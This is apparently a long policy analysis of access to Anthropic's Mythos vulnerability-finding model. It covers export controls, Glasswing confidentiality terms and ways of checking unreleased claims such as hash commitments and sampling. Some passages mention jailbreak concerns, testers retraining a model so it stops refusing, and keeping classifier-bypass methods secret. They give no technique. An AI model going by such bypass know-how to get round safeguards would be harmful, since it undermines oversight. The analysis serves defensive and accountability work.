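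The Federal Reserve waited longer. It had helped raise the alarm on 7 April, but on 15 July Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was still trying to get Mythos and other advanced models for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, puts the gap at three months or more. CNBC could not determine whether the Fed had got access since.

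The Fed had two uses for the model. Warsh spoke of patching the Fed's own vulnerabilities, which matter to every bank that holds an account with it. The Fed also supervises banks, and a supervisor that has never used the model has to rely on the banks to explain what flaws it found and how urgent the repairs are. Without Mythos, the Fed could still look for flaws with other models and ordinary security tools, but it was less well equipped than some of the banks it oversees.

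European supervisors had strong legal powers but no access to the model. ActuIA concludes that the European Central Bank has "a framework, not a tool". The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to manage the risks in their technology. Article 26 covers threat-led penetration testing, in which authorised testers imitate the methods of real attackers to see how far they can get. But DORA does not entitle a bank, its testers or its supervisor to use a private company's model.

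That criticism is partly fair. Elderson was asking banks to deal more quickly with problems the ECB had been raising for years, and a bank can replace an unsupported server or patch faster without Mythos. But testing is a weakness, because if attackers get a model of this class before a bank's testers do, the bank may pass a test that is easier than the attack it will face.

The UK authorities took a similar position. On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that the newest models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, and do it faster and more cheaply. They told firms to make sure boards understood the risk, to budget for replacing software that suppliers no longer support, and to find and fix more flaws more quickly, with automation where appropriate. They also told firms to track the outside software they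 use, including open-source code, and to prepare to recover quickly from an attack.

The authorities did not mention Mythos or say how a bank might get access to it. They said their statement was meant to bring together existing expectations, not introduce new ones. Two weeks later Bailey, whose institution had signed the statement, said it was "very important that there is access". The advice was sound whatever tools a bank had, but Bailey evidently did not think it could replace the model.

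### How Washington came to share the choice

On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role in choosing such partners. He had postponed signing a version of it in May. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models.

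Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber skills. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence for new models.

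The length of the government's turn, which comes before the partners', had been in dispute. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic estimates, a 30-day turn would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of it, and a 90-day turn between a quarter and a half.

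The order also tried to help some organisations that Glasswing had missed. It directed the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to check reported flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute patches. The White House launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gold Eagle was to use models such as Mythos to send defenders prioritised warnings and repair instructions.

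For many community banks, a warning to update a specific program by a certain date may be more useful than the model itself. A bank with three technical staff could easily get more findings from Mythos than it could check, but it could act on such a warning the same afternoon. The bank would still need some way to test its own set-up.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary framework, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law. That law restricts what American companies may send abroad, but it also covers "deemed exports", which occur when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. A bank that let an Indian engineer use Mythos 5 in its Manhattan office would therefore have counted as exporting it.

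Officials were concerned about both jailbreaks and Anthropic's choice of partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted after Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude, raised concerns about jailbreaks. The administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. The second concern did not depend on how strong Fable's safeguards were.

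After the directive, some early partners still had access to the older Mythos Preview, including the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin argues that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. A partner that had stayed on the old version could be better off than one that had moved to the new one.

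On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies and to their foreign employees. His letter listed the approved organisations in an annex that he could change "at any time". Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed offline. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 that day also went only to partners the government had approved, so by then officials were influencing access to both companies' newest models.

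Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

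Even after the formal ban ended, a foreign bank or agency could not get Mythos 5 without Washington's cooperation. Anthropic had restored the model only to the approved American organisations and was still working with the government to extend it to other Glasswing partners at home and overseas.

### What happened to ENISA

The clearest example is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate, and Anthropic offered to let ENISA into Glasswing. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* says ENISA would have been the first European body with such access. The June directive then forbade this kind of sharing. Constantin counts ENISA among those cut off, although it seems to have lost an offer of access rather than a working account.

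ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September, and then only for defensive use. By then Anthropic had released version 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. The UK AI Security Institute had been one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original model, but it did not receive 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

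The directive explains only part of the delay. Techzine reports that the two sides also spent months arguing about what kind of access to give and how much. Washington could block a European agency's access, but it did not stop OpenAI, also an American company, from supplying ENISA. OpenAI had already given the agency its GPT-5.6-Cyber model and access to GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

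Some European lawmakers called the US power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed why the EU needed its own advanced AI. Developing that AI would take years and would not have helped a bank in Frankfurt in June. Their complaint about dependence is still hard to answer, because ENISA could do nothing about a decision that the Commerce Department made in an afternoon.

### Who should choose

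The best argument for letting the developer choose is speed. Anthropic had about fifty partners when it announced the model, whereas American agencies had 60 days just to design a framework. The developer also knows the model best, sees the logs and can cut off a partner that misuses it. CrowdStrike, a security company and Glasswing partner, says "Model safety is the builder's responsibility", while security companies look after how customers deploy the model. CrowdStrike sells deployment security, so it has an interest in this division of labour.

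Letting several developers choose separately who gets early access may also be safer than having one authority choose for everyone. When Anthropic kept British banks waiting, the banks could turn to OpenAI. If a single official had controlled the only list, leaving the banks off by mistake would have shut them out of both companies' models.

But a quick choice can still be a bad one. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said that these tools "need to be in the hands of the right people". A bank cannot tell from this whether it qualifies or what it would have to change to qualify. Anthropic's description of its unnamed partners as builders or maintainers of critical software could cover thousands of applicants.

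Published criteria would let a bank prepare. If the criteria were, for example, a certain volume of payments, staff able to triage findings, and logins that resist phishing, a rejected bank could see which one it had failed and fix the problem or appeal. Criteria could also reflect knowledge that Anthropic lacks. Losing a medium-sized bank that handles payments for thirty smaller ones may be more dangerous than losing a bank with twice as many customers, and the country's central bank is much more likely than Anthropic to know that.

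Another reason for selection criteria is that Anthropic's partners are also its customers, and some of them resell its models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked JPMorganChase to win business, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic has not published how it compared the candidates.

Some critics want more than clear criteria. Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, which was not in Glasswing, objected to leaving the understanding of such models to a few companies and said that security usually improves "through scrutiny". Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, said access should be "evenly distributed and not concentrated in the hands of the few". Zemlin's view carries more weight because his organisation was among the few with access. Public criteria would not guarantee wide access, since a strict test could be public and still exclude almost everyone, including most community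 banks.

Defenders of private choice can reply that criteria take time to write and that dishonest applicants can study them. Each additional partner also brings more staff and contractors who might leak access, as happened through one of Anthropic's vendors in April. Public criteria may also mean government control in practice. In June, government control meant a list in an annex that was drawn up without published reasons and could be changed at will. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the government's handling of GPT-5.6 that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

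The reply about June is weaker than it looks. Lutnick used his own discretion, so his decision doesn't show that a published standard would turn out badly. Anthropic had done much the same in April, but Lutnick had the power to enforce his decision on everyone. Anthropic objected on 12 June that the government should block a release only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A British bank could reasonably have asked Anthropic for the same things in May.

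It is more defensible for developers to run the access and remain free to refuse applicants they think unsafe, while financial supervisors help set a published test and nominate the banks whose failure would spread furthest. The executive order allows this because it has developers and officials choose partners together, but it sets no criteria for the choice. The order is also American, whereas Bailey, who heads the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial rules, wanted a global approach because damage from a cyberattack crosses borders so easily.

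The European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are drawing up their own plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. European officials could use the platform to test a model like Mythos, but only if its American developer agreed to supply it and the US government allowed this.

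## What did the confidentiality terms forbid, and why were they loosened?

Neither Anthropic nor any partner appears to have published the confidentiality terms that limited what Glasswing's partners could say in the programme's first weeks. Outsiders know them only from a short statement by Anthropic, press reports and how the partners behaved.

### A ban without an NDA

Most press accounts describe a ban. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026) says partners were "barred from sharing the findings from their work", and American Banker refers to a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic denies that there was a specific Glasswing NDA but told Babu that the agreements partners signed contained confidentiality protections.

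The two accounts are compatible. A confidentiality clause in a service agreement binds a company as firmly as a separate NDA, and Anthropic denied only that a separate NDA existed. Its announcement that partners could now share their findings implied that they previously could not, at least not freely.

The extent of the ban is less clear. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes findings as going to Anthropic and not to other defenders. But Anthropic said in June that partners had shared information and best practices with one another within the first weeks, so the terms probably restricted sharing outside the group more than sharing within it. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* inferred a ban from Anthropic's plan to share the findings itself. That is weak evidence, since Anthropic could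 publish a summary without barring partners from discussing their findings.

Some banks also said more than a strict ban would have allowed. Executives at Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and BNY confirmed on their spring earnings calls that they had the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic did not tell partners until mid-May that they were generally free to disclose their involvement, but the banks may have asked permission. On 13 May, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that large banks were already helping to inform smaller ones about what they had found. Anthropic was telling partners about the new terms that week, so either the new terms already covered this sharing or the old ones had not ruled it out.

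The most similar public document to the Glasswing agreements is Anthropic's standard contract for business customers. It says customers own what the model produces for them, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. If the Glasswing agreements had the same clause, a bank owned the list of flaws that the model found in its code, and the agreements would have needed another clause to stop the bank from sharing that list.

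Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* also let either side disclose the other's confidential information when a law or court order requires it, though the disclosing side must generally give notice and cooperate with efforts to narrow the disclosure. A bank bound by similar wording could answer a legal demand from its regulator, but the exception would not let it volunteer a warning to a smaller bank.

Software companies have restricted what customers say about their products for decades. Some database licences include "DeWitt clauses", which forbid customers to publish performance tests without the maker's consent, and some bug-bounty programmes pay researchers for reporting flaws only if they stay quiet about them. Anthropic (2024) included a broad clause of this kind in its terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud. Neither side could make public statements about the customer's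 use without the other's permission, so a customer who found the model disappointing would have needed Anthropic's consent to say so publicly. Whether the Glasswing agreements had a similar clause is unknown.

### How much silence each reason justifies

Withholding the details of an unfixed flaw is the easiest kind of secrecy to defend, but it is justified only until people have had time to install a patch.

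The risk of helping attackers doesn't justify withholding totals. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic published those figures on 22 May, and an attacker can't use them. An attacker also can't use the number of hours that staff spend checking each report.

Flaws in shared software are a harder case. Suppose a partner bank finds the missing length check in the invented payment program. It has to tell the program's maker, but it could also warn the hundreds of other banks that use the program, so they could block messages with very long names while they wait for the patch. But if each bank passes the warning to five people, more than a thousand people will know about an unfixed flaw, and any of them could leak it. A sensible compromise is to tell a small group of vetted banks how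 to protect themselves without explaining how the attack works. Terms that kept every finding inside Glasswing would have forbidden that too.

Babu reports that the partners' second reason was fear of becoming targets. An attacker who learns that a bank has found a thousand weaknesses has a good reason to attack before the bank repairs them. The danger lasts until the repairs are finished, which could take quite a long time. At an Anthropic event in New York in May, Jamie Dimon said JPMorganChase could probably deal with the flaws in its own applications in "a year or so" (American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*).

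Anthropic named JPMorganChase as a partner on the first day, so keeping the bank's membership secret could not have protected it. A bank that fears attack also has no need to hide results that Anthropic has combined with other banks' results. If ten banks together reported that a fifth of Mythos's findings were false alarms, nobody could tell from that which bank was weakest.

Partners also have ordinary commercial secrets, which Anthropic's statement did not mention. A bank can reasonably keep its source code private forever. Its bill for using the model is less sensitive, because Anthropic publishes the price per token, so the bill would mainly reveal how much code the bank had scanned. To protect their sales, security companies among the partners might also prefer to withhold indefinitely any comparison in which Mythos beats their own products or loses to a cheaper model.

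### Four restraints that look alike from outside

When a bank says nothing about what Mythos found, the contract is only one possible explanation.

| Restraint | What it hides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's contract with Anthropic | Until mid-May 2026, findings from the programme and, for many partners, their involvement | When Anthropic and the partner agree; Anthropic loosened it in May 2026 |
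| Coordinated disclosure | Technical details of a flaw | Normally 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after an earlier patch |
| The bank's own secrecy and supervisory rules | Weak points in its systems, examiners' conclusions, reports of suspicious payments | No fixed date; some disclosures need a regulator's approval |
| The developer's trade secrets | Training methods, unpublished test results, customers' usage | No fixed date; the developer decides |

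Suppose the partner bank finds the payment flaw on 1 May. At first, both the contract and coordinated disclosure keep the flaw from going public. Later that month Anthropic loosens the contract, and the bank can warn a community bank, though it still shouldn't publish the details. The maker releases a patch on 10 June, so the details, including the missing length check, can come out around 25 July. But the bank might never say how many of its own machines ran the faulty program or how long they stayed exposed, and Anthropic might never say how many wrong guesses the model made before it found the flaw.

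In the United States, a bank that wants to disclose examiners' conclusions about it has generally needed permission, because regulators treat those conclusions as confidential supervisory information. Two American bank regulators proposed relaxing their rules in June and August, according to a memo by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). The changes would let banks make some disclosures without asking first. If an examiner criticised a bank for being too slow to fix problems Mythos found, the criticism would be evidence about the model, but the public might never see it.

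Regulators also kept two warnings about Mythos private, though no contract with Anthropic required them to. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, emailed a warning about the model to banks' technology chiefs in April, but the public learned of it only in July, after a request under access-to-information law (Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). Also in April, Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell met the heads of the large American banks. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a commentary posted on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, says that meeting left no written record or public statement. It argues that officials should at least give attendees a confidential written summary, because otherwise a bank could not later show what the officials had told it to do.

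### The change in May

Anthropic announced on 18 May that it was revising the terms, and had begun telling partners the week before. Partners could now generally say they were in Glasswing. They could also share findings, best practices, tools and code from the programme with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators and other government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Responsible-disclosure norms still applied, so partners had to allow time for patches and hold back details that would help an attacker.

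The same day, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, published a letter asking Anthropic for much the same thing. He wrote that Anthropic had made partners sign an NDA that stopped them from telling other organisations about critical flaws, and he urged the company to nullify that part. He argued that a large hospital or utility with Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar software, but accepted some vetting of who receives such warnings.

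Gottheimer wanted partners to be free to share information with trusted companies and government agencies, so that people who might be attacked could be warned. Anthropic went further and also let partners talk to journalists and the public. The wider permission also allowed them to say how well the model worked.

A press release from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), presents the change as following his letter. That is doubtful, because Quartz says he sent the letter on Monday 18 May, when Anthropic had already been telling partners about the new terms for several days. He may have raised the matter privately before that. The letter could also explain why Anthropic spoke publicly that Monday.

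Anthropic says it loosened the terms because the programme had "matured" and wider sharing would do the most for defence. It was also under pressure from competitors and regulators. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* points out that about a week before the announcement, OpenAI had launched Daybreak, which let anyone ask to have their code scanned. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors* described the change as inevitable given the growing pressure from rivals and regulators. Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, at Andrew Bailey's request, on flaws that Mythos had found in the financial system. It would have been awkward to give that briefing while forbidding a bank to warn other banks.

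None of this shows which pressure mattered most. The simplest explanation is that the old terms no longer worked. Partners had found thousands of flaws, many organisations outside the programme needed to make repairs, and the large banks were already talking to the small ones.

Gottheimer's letter also asked OpenAI to let members of Trusted Access for Cyber share serious vulnerabilities, ways of exploiting them and risks of misuse. He sent copies to Sam Altman, Bessent and the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft and the main intelligence agencies. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It may have thought a reply unnecessary because it had said in April that it wanted participants to "share what they discover" (OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026)).

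The special terms that OpenAI later posted for organisations joining the programme are consistent with that. They forbid members to share their logins or resell access, but they do not ban sharing findings, and they expressly permit responsible disclosure. However, these terms supplement OpenAI's general services agreement, and a confidentiality clause in that agreement could still apply.

### What stayed closed

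Anthropic had allowed partners to speak but did not require them to. Cloudflare did so at once. Its security chief, Grant Bourzikas, published a useful first-hand assessment on 18 May, describing Mythos Preview as similar to other bug-finding models, except that it could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

Four days later Anthropic published totals for the whole programme. It said its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and that several had told it they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. It did not say how many of the partners' reports had proved false, but it did give a figure for its own scan of open-source software. There, it said, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the reports that the model rated most serious and rejected 165, or about one in eleven. Anthropic could have published the partners' rejection rate without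 identifying any flaws, provided the partners had kept count.

Also missing was the cost of finding a confirmed flaw, including the wages of the people who check the reports, which a bank would want to know before paying for Mythos. Suppose a scan costs $15,000 and yields 30 reports, each of which takes a $100-an-hour engineer five hours to check. The checking costs another $15,000. If 20 of the reports are real, each real flaw costs $1,500 to find, but if only five are real, each costs $6,000. A bank can't tell which figure is closer to the truth from the price list or the total number of flaws.

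By mid-April, six large banks (JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and BNY) had signed up to OpenAI's programme, and all six reportedly had or soon got access to Mythos. A bank with access to both could have run Mythos and its main rival, OpenAI's model, on the same old payment code and reported which found more flaws. None appears to have published such a comparison.

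The new terms did not satisfy Anthropic's critics. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier called the company's refusal to release details "a big problem" and said he didn't understand something about its figures (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). On 22 May Anthropic had started a public ledger of the flaws it was disclosing, but according to Garrity (2026), who tracks such disclosures for the security company VulnCheck, it did not update the ledger until about the beginning of September. The partner agreements cannot explain that gap, because Anthropic controlled the ledger.

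### What the banks have said

At the launch, JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, called Glasswing a "unique, early stage opportunity" to evaluate new tools (American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*). A week later, the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described Mythos as part of a "continuum" the bank had long been dealing with. BNY's Robin Vince called it an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology".

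Executives at other banks were just as general. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, spoke of "continuous improvement" to the bank's systems (American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*). David Solomon said Goldman Sachs was increasing its investment in security but that there was "nothing new in that focus", according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*. None of these executives said how many flaws the model had found, how serious they were or how many reports had been wrong.

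The banks seem to have been more worried in private. Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research firm Evident, told American Banker that large banks were saying they needed a year to make the necessary updates. Dimon gave almost the same estimate in public soon afterwards, which makes her account more credible.

The fullest description came from anonymous sources, who told Reuters in May that Mythos was finding several hundred to thousands of flaws rated low to moderate, and that it was very good at chaining minor weaknesses into a serious one. Banks were patching within days some flaws that they might once have left for weeks. Anthropic, by contrast, said that most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws.

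Both statements could be true. "Most partners" might not include the banks, and the source who described lesser flaws did not say there were no serious ones. The banks and Anthropic may also have rated severity differently, since a chain of three minor flaws can be given three low ratings or one high rating. A table from one named bank would settle much of this. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the banks' findings.

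Most European banks lacked the model, so they had nothing to report. S&P Global contacted several of the largest in May, and most declined to comment or did not reply. ING said it was working with suppliers inside Glasswing to put immediate protections in place. Outsiders could learn very little about Mythos from that statement.

After 18 May, banks became more open about taking part, but their remarks about the model stayed vague, which suggests that the contract was not the main thing keeping them quiet. In June, for example, news spread that Fifth Third, an American regional bank, had been invited to join (PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026)). In July Dimon compared releasing Mythos widely to "giving ballistic missiles to individuals", as Quartz (2026) reported. The remark conveys how dangerous he thought the model was, but not what his bank had found.

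In October, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank had brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help fix flaws that Mythos and other advanced models had found. They joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff already working on the fixes (Faridi (2026), in *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses*). A bank would not expand a team of that size by a third to fix trivial bugs, so this is good evidence that the work was real. It doesn't show how much of the work came from Mythos, because Moynihan counted the models together.

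The banks' own caution, reinforced by supervisory rules, therefore looks like a bigger obstacle to public evidence than the Glasswing terms were. The new terms may still have helped a great deal without producing public evidence, because a community bank that got a useful warning from JPMorganChase in June would have had no reason to announce it.

Anthropic has told one detailed story about a bank, in its May update. It said that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank detect and prevent a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer, after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This type of fraud is common and the story is plausible. But Anthropic did not name the bank, give a date or explain what the model did, so outsiders can't tell whether Mythos detected something everyone else had missed or helped a clerk look into a payment that already seemed suspicious.

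Anthropic also didn't say how many legitimate payments the model had flagged. If it examined 10,000 transfers and flagged 500, staff would have had to clear 499 legitimate ones to stop the one fraud. Saving $1.5 million might still justify that work, but the result would be much less impressive than if the model had flagged only the fraud.

Bank secrecy explains some of the missing details. A bank has to protect its customer, and an American bank may not reveal whether it has filed a suspicious activity report, the confidential notice banks send to the government about possible crimes. But American regulators have said that banks may discuss the fraud with the customers those reports are about, as long as they don't reveal the report (Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*). If the bank is American, it could probably confirm what Mythos did without naming the customer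 or mentioning any report. An unpatched flaw can't explain the missing details, because the attacker deceived people and Anthropic described no flaw in the bank's software.

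## How can a claim be checked when the model is withheld?

Outsiders can't check the story of the stopped wire transfer, but they can at least partly check some of Anthropic's other claims. Secrecy limits critics too. In June, Schneier wrote that the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models was "just not true". A reader replied that Schneier couldn't say that either without the unreleased data.

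People without access to the model have five main sources of evidence: outside testers, cryptographic commitments, expert checks on a sample of findings, public vulnerability records, and organizations that have seen the secret material.

### Outside testers

The closest substitute for using a model is reading the results of an independent tester who has used it. The strength of that evidence depends on what the developer lets the tester do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), published three months before Mythos Preview, describes three levels of access.

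With black-box access, the lowest level, testers send requests and read the answers, and the developer tells them little about the model. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and get substantial background information. With white-box access, they can inspect everything inside the model and retrain it, for example to see what it does once it no longer refuses requests. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update. They suggest white-box access when a model's abilities have increased sharply or when the release decision depends on the test, and both are true of Mythos Preview.

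Time matters as much as access, because a short test is much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a certain flaw once in every 200 attempts. A tester with time for 20 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, and would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An attacker can keep trying for months. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

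Testers also need to know which version they have, because Fable 5's classifiers hide much of what Mythos 5 can do. If the developer withdraws a version, nobody can repeat the test when someone disputes the result.

The UK institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview is good evidence because a government body ran its own tests and published the results. But the testers explicitly directed the model to attack vulnerable networks and gave it the network access to do so, according to the institute's account, which OODA Loop reposted. The results therefore show what Mythos can do when somebody directs it to attack a weak target, but not how it would do against a bank whose security staff are watching.

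Other outside tests are less independent. In its May update, Anthropic cited two academic tests of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and said further down that it had supported the development of both. That support is a reason to give more weight to tests the developer had no part in, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

Checking a claim also depends on who may publish test results. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the ways to protect a developer's secrets, and a tester who learns how to get around a model's classifiers should keep the method secret. But suppose five firms test a model, three find it no better than a cheaper one, and their contracts let the developer veto publication. The public might then see only the two favourable reports, both of them honest. A better contract would protect the technical details and leave the tester free to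 publish its conclusions.

A developer can also refuse to give a tester access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before its release on 1 September, although it gave similar American organisations access. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The US government's influence over foreign access to Mythos may have contributed.

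The institute has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, which lets it judge whether a new model is better than the last, but its record now has a gap. Nothing about the episode suggests that Mythos 5.1 was unusually dangerous or disappointing. American testers may have told Anthropic everything it needed to know, but that helps the public only if they publish their results. This kind of testing also depends on the developer's goodwill. A tester who can lose access has some reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if the institute has never acted on that reason.

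### Committing to a secret

A developer can prove that it had a description of a flaw on a certain date without revealing the description. It does this with a hash function, a public formula that turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its string, or to write two documents that give the same string.

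In the payment example, the researcher writes a report on 1 March that describes the missing length check and includes a message that triggers it. She runs the report through the hash function and publishes only the resulting string, which is useless to an attacker. In June, once the banks have had time to install the patch, she publishes the report. Anyone can then run it through the same function, and a match with the string from March shows that she had exactly this report in March. The report has to be detailed, because if it contained only the program's name, an attacker could hash the names of thousands of programs until one matched.

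Anthropic did this on 7 April, when Carlini and colleagues published hashes, made with a standard function called SHA-3, of reports and exploits that they could not yet describe. The post's appendix lists 15 hashes, and the documents behind them include attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography software (Anthropic). The researchers promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August.

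They acknowledged in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file until somebody reveals the file, which "could be empty".

The public ledger that Anthropic started in May uses the same method on a larger scale. By 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 7,349 hashes. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash stands for a structured document that gives the project, the flaw's location, when it was discovered, a description and the steps to reproduce it. The listed fields do not include which model found the flaw, how many attempts it made or how much a person helped.

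Even if a bug report matches its published hash, the match doesn't prove the most interesting part of the claim, which is how the flaw was found. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They say that Mythos Preview found it during about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50. To their credit, the researchers volunteered these figures. But a hash of the bug report would have matched just as well if the model had needed a million runs, or if an engineer had found the flaw by hand.

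A hash also can't show whether the model discovered a flaw or recalled it from training data. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), a hostile blog post, argues that the model's training data included a 2007 fix for the FreeBSD flaw. A hash commitment made in April could not settle whether that is true.

A dishonest developer could publish hashes of a hundred guesses and reveal only the five that were right. Anthropic guards against this by keeping every hash in the ledger and marking those it withdraws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 245 withdrawn findings among the 2,736 in the ledger around the start of September. Not all of these were mistakes, because Anthropic gives an edited report a new hash and withdraws the old one. But the ledger can only expose failures among findings Anthropic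 chose to enter. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, so more than 30,000 had no hash.

The date also needs outside confirmation. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Garrity found that Anthropic's stated dates for revealing findings were also unreliable, because the company had updated the ledger in bulk. A copy that someone else saved is better evidence. For example, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message sent to a public mailing list on open-source security on 23 May, reported that the dashboard claimed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in 281 projects. Anyone can compare later versions of the dashboard with that message.

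To prove a success rate with a published hash, a developer would have to commit to a plan before doing the work. It could write a plan that names the programs to scan and the number of runs, publish the plan's hash, and afterwards release the plan with every result, including the runs that found nothing.

### Checking a sample

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six security firms hired by Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%).

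Anthropic then assumed that the same rate would hold for the rest of the 6,202. Multiplying 6,202 by 62.4% gives about 3,870, which the company described as "nearly 3,900" serious flaws.

If the 1,752 were a random sample, this would be an excellent estimate, and the true total would probably be between about 3,750 and 4,000. But Anthropic did not say that the sample was random, and its descriptions of the process suggest it wasn't. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they sent the most severe bugs to human reviewers, and according to the dashboard, critical and high-severity findings get priority. If the firms received the clearest and most serious of the 6,202 first, the remaining 4,450 would contain a larger share of doubtful cases.

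| Share of the 4,450 unchecked findings that prove high or critical | Total, including the 1,094 already confirmed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4,654 |
| 62.4% (Anthropic's assumption) | 3,873 |
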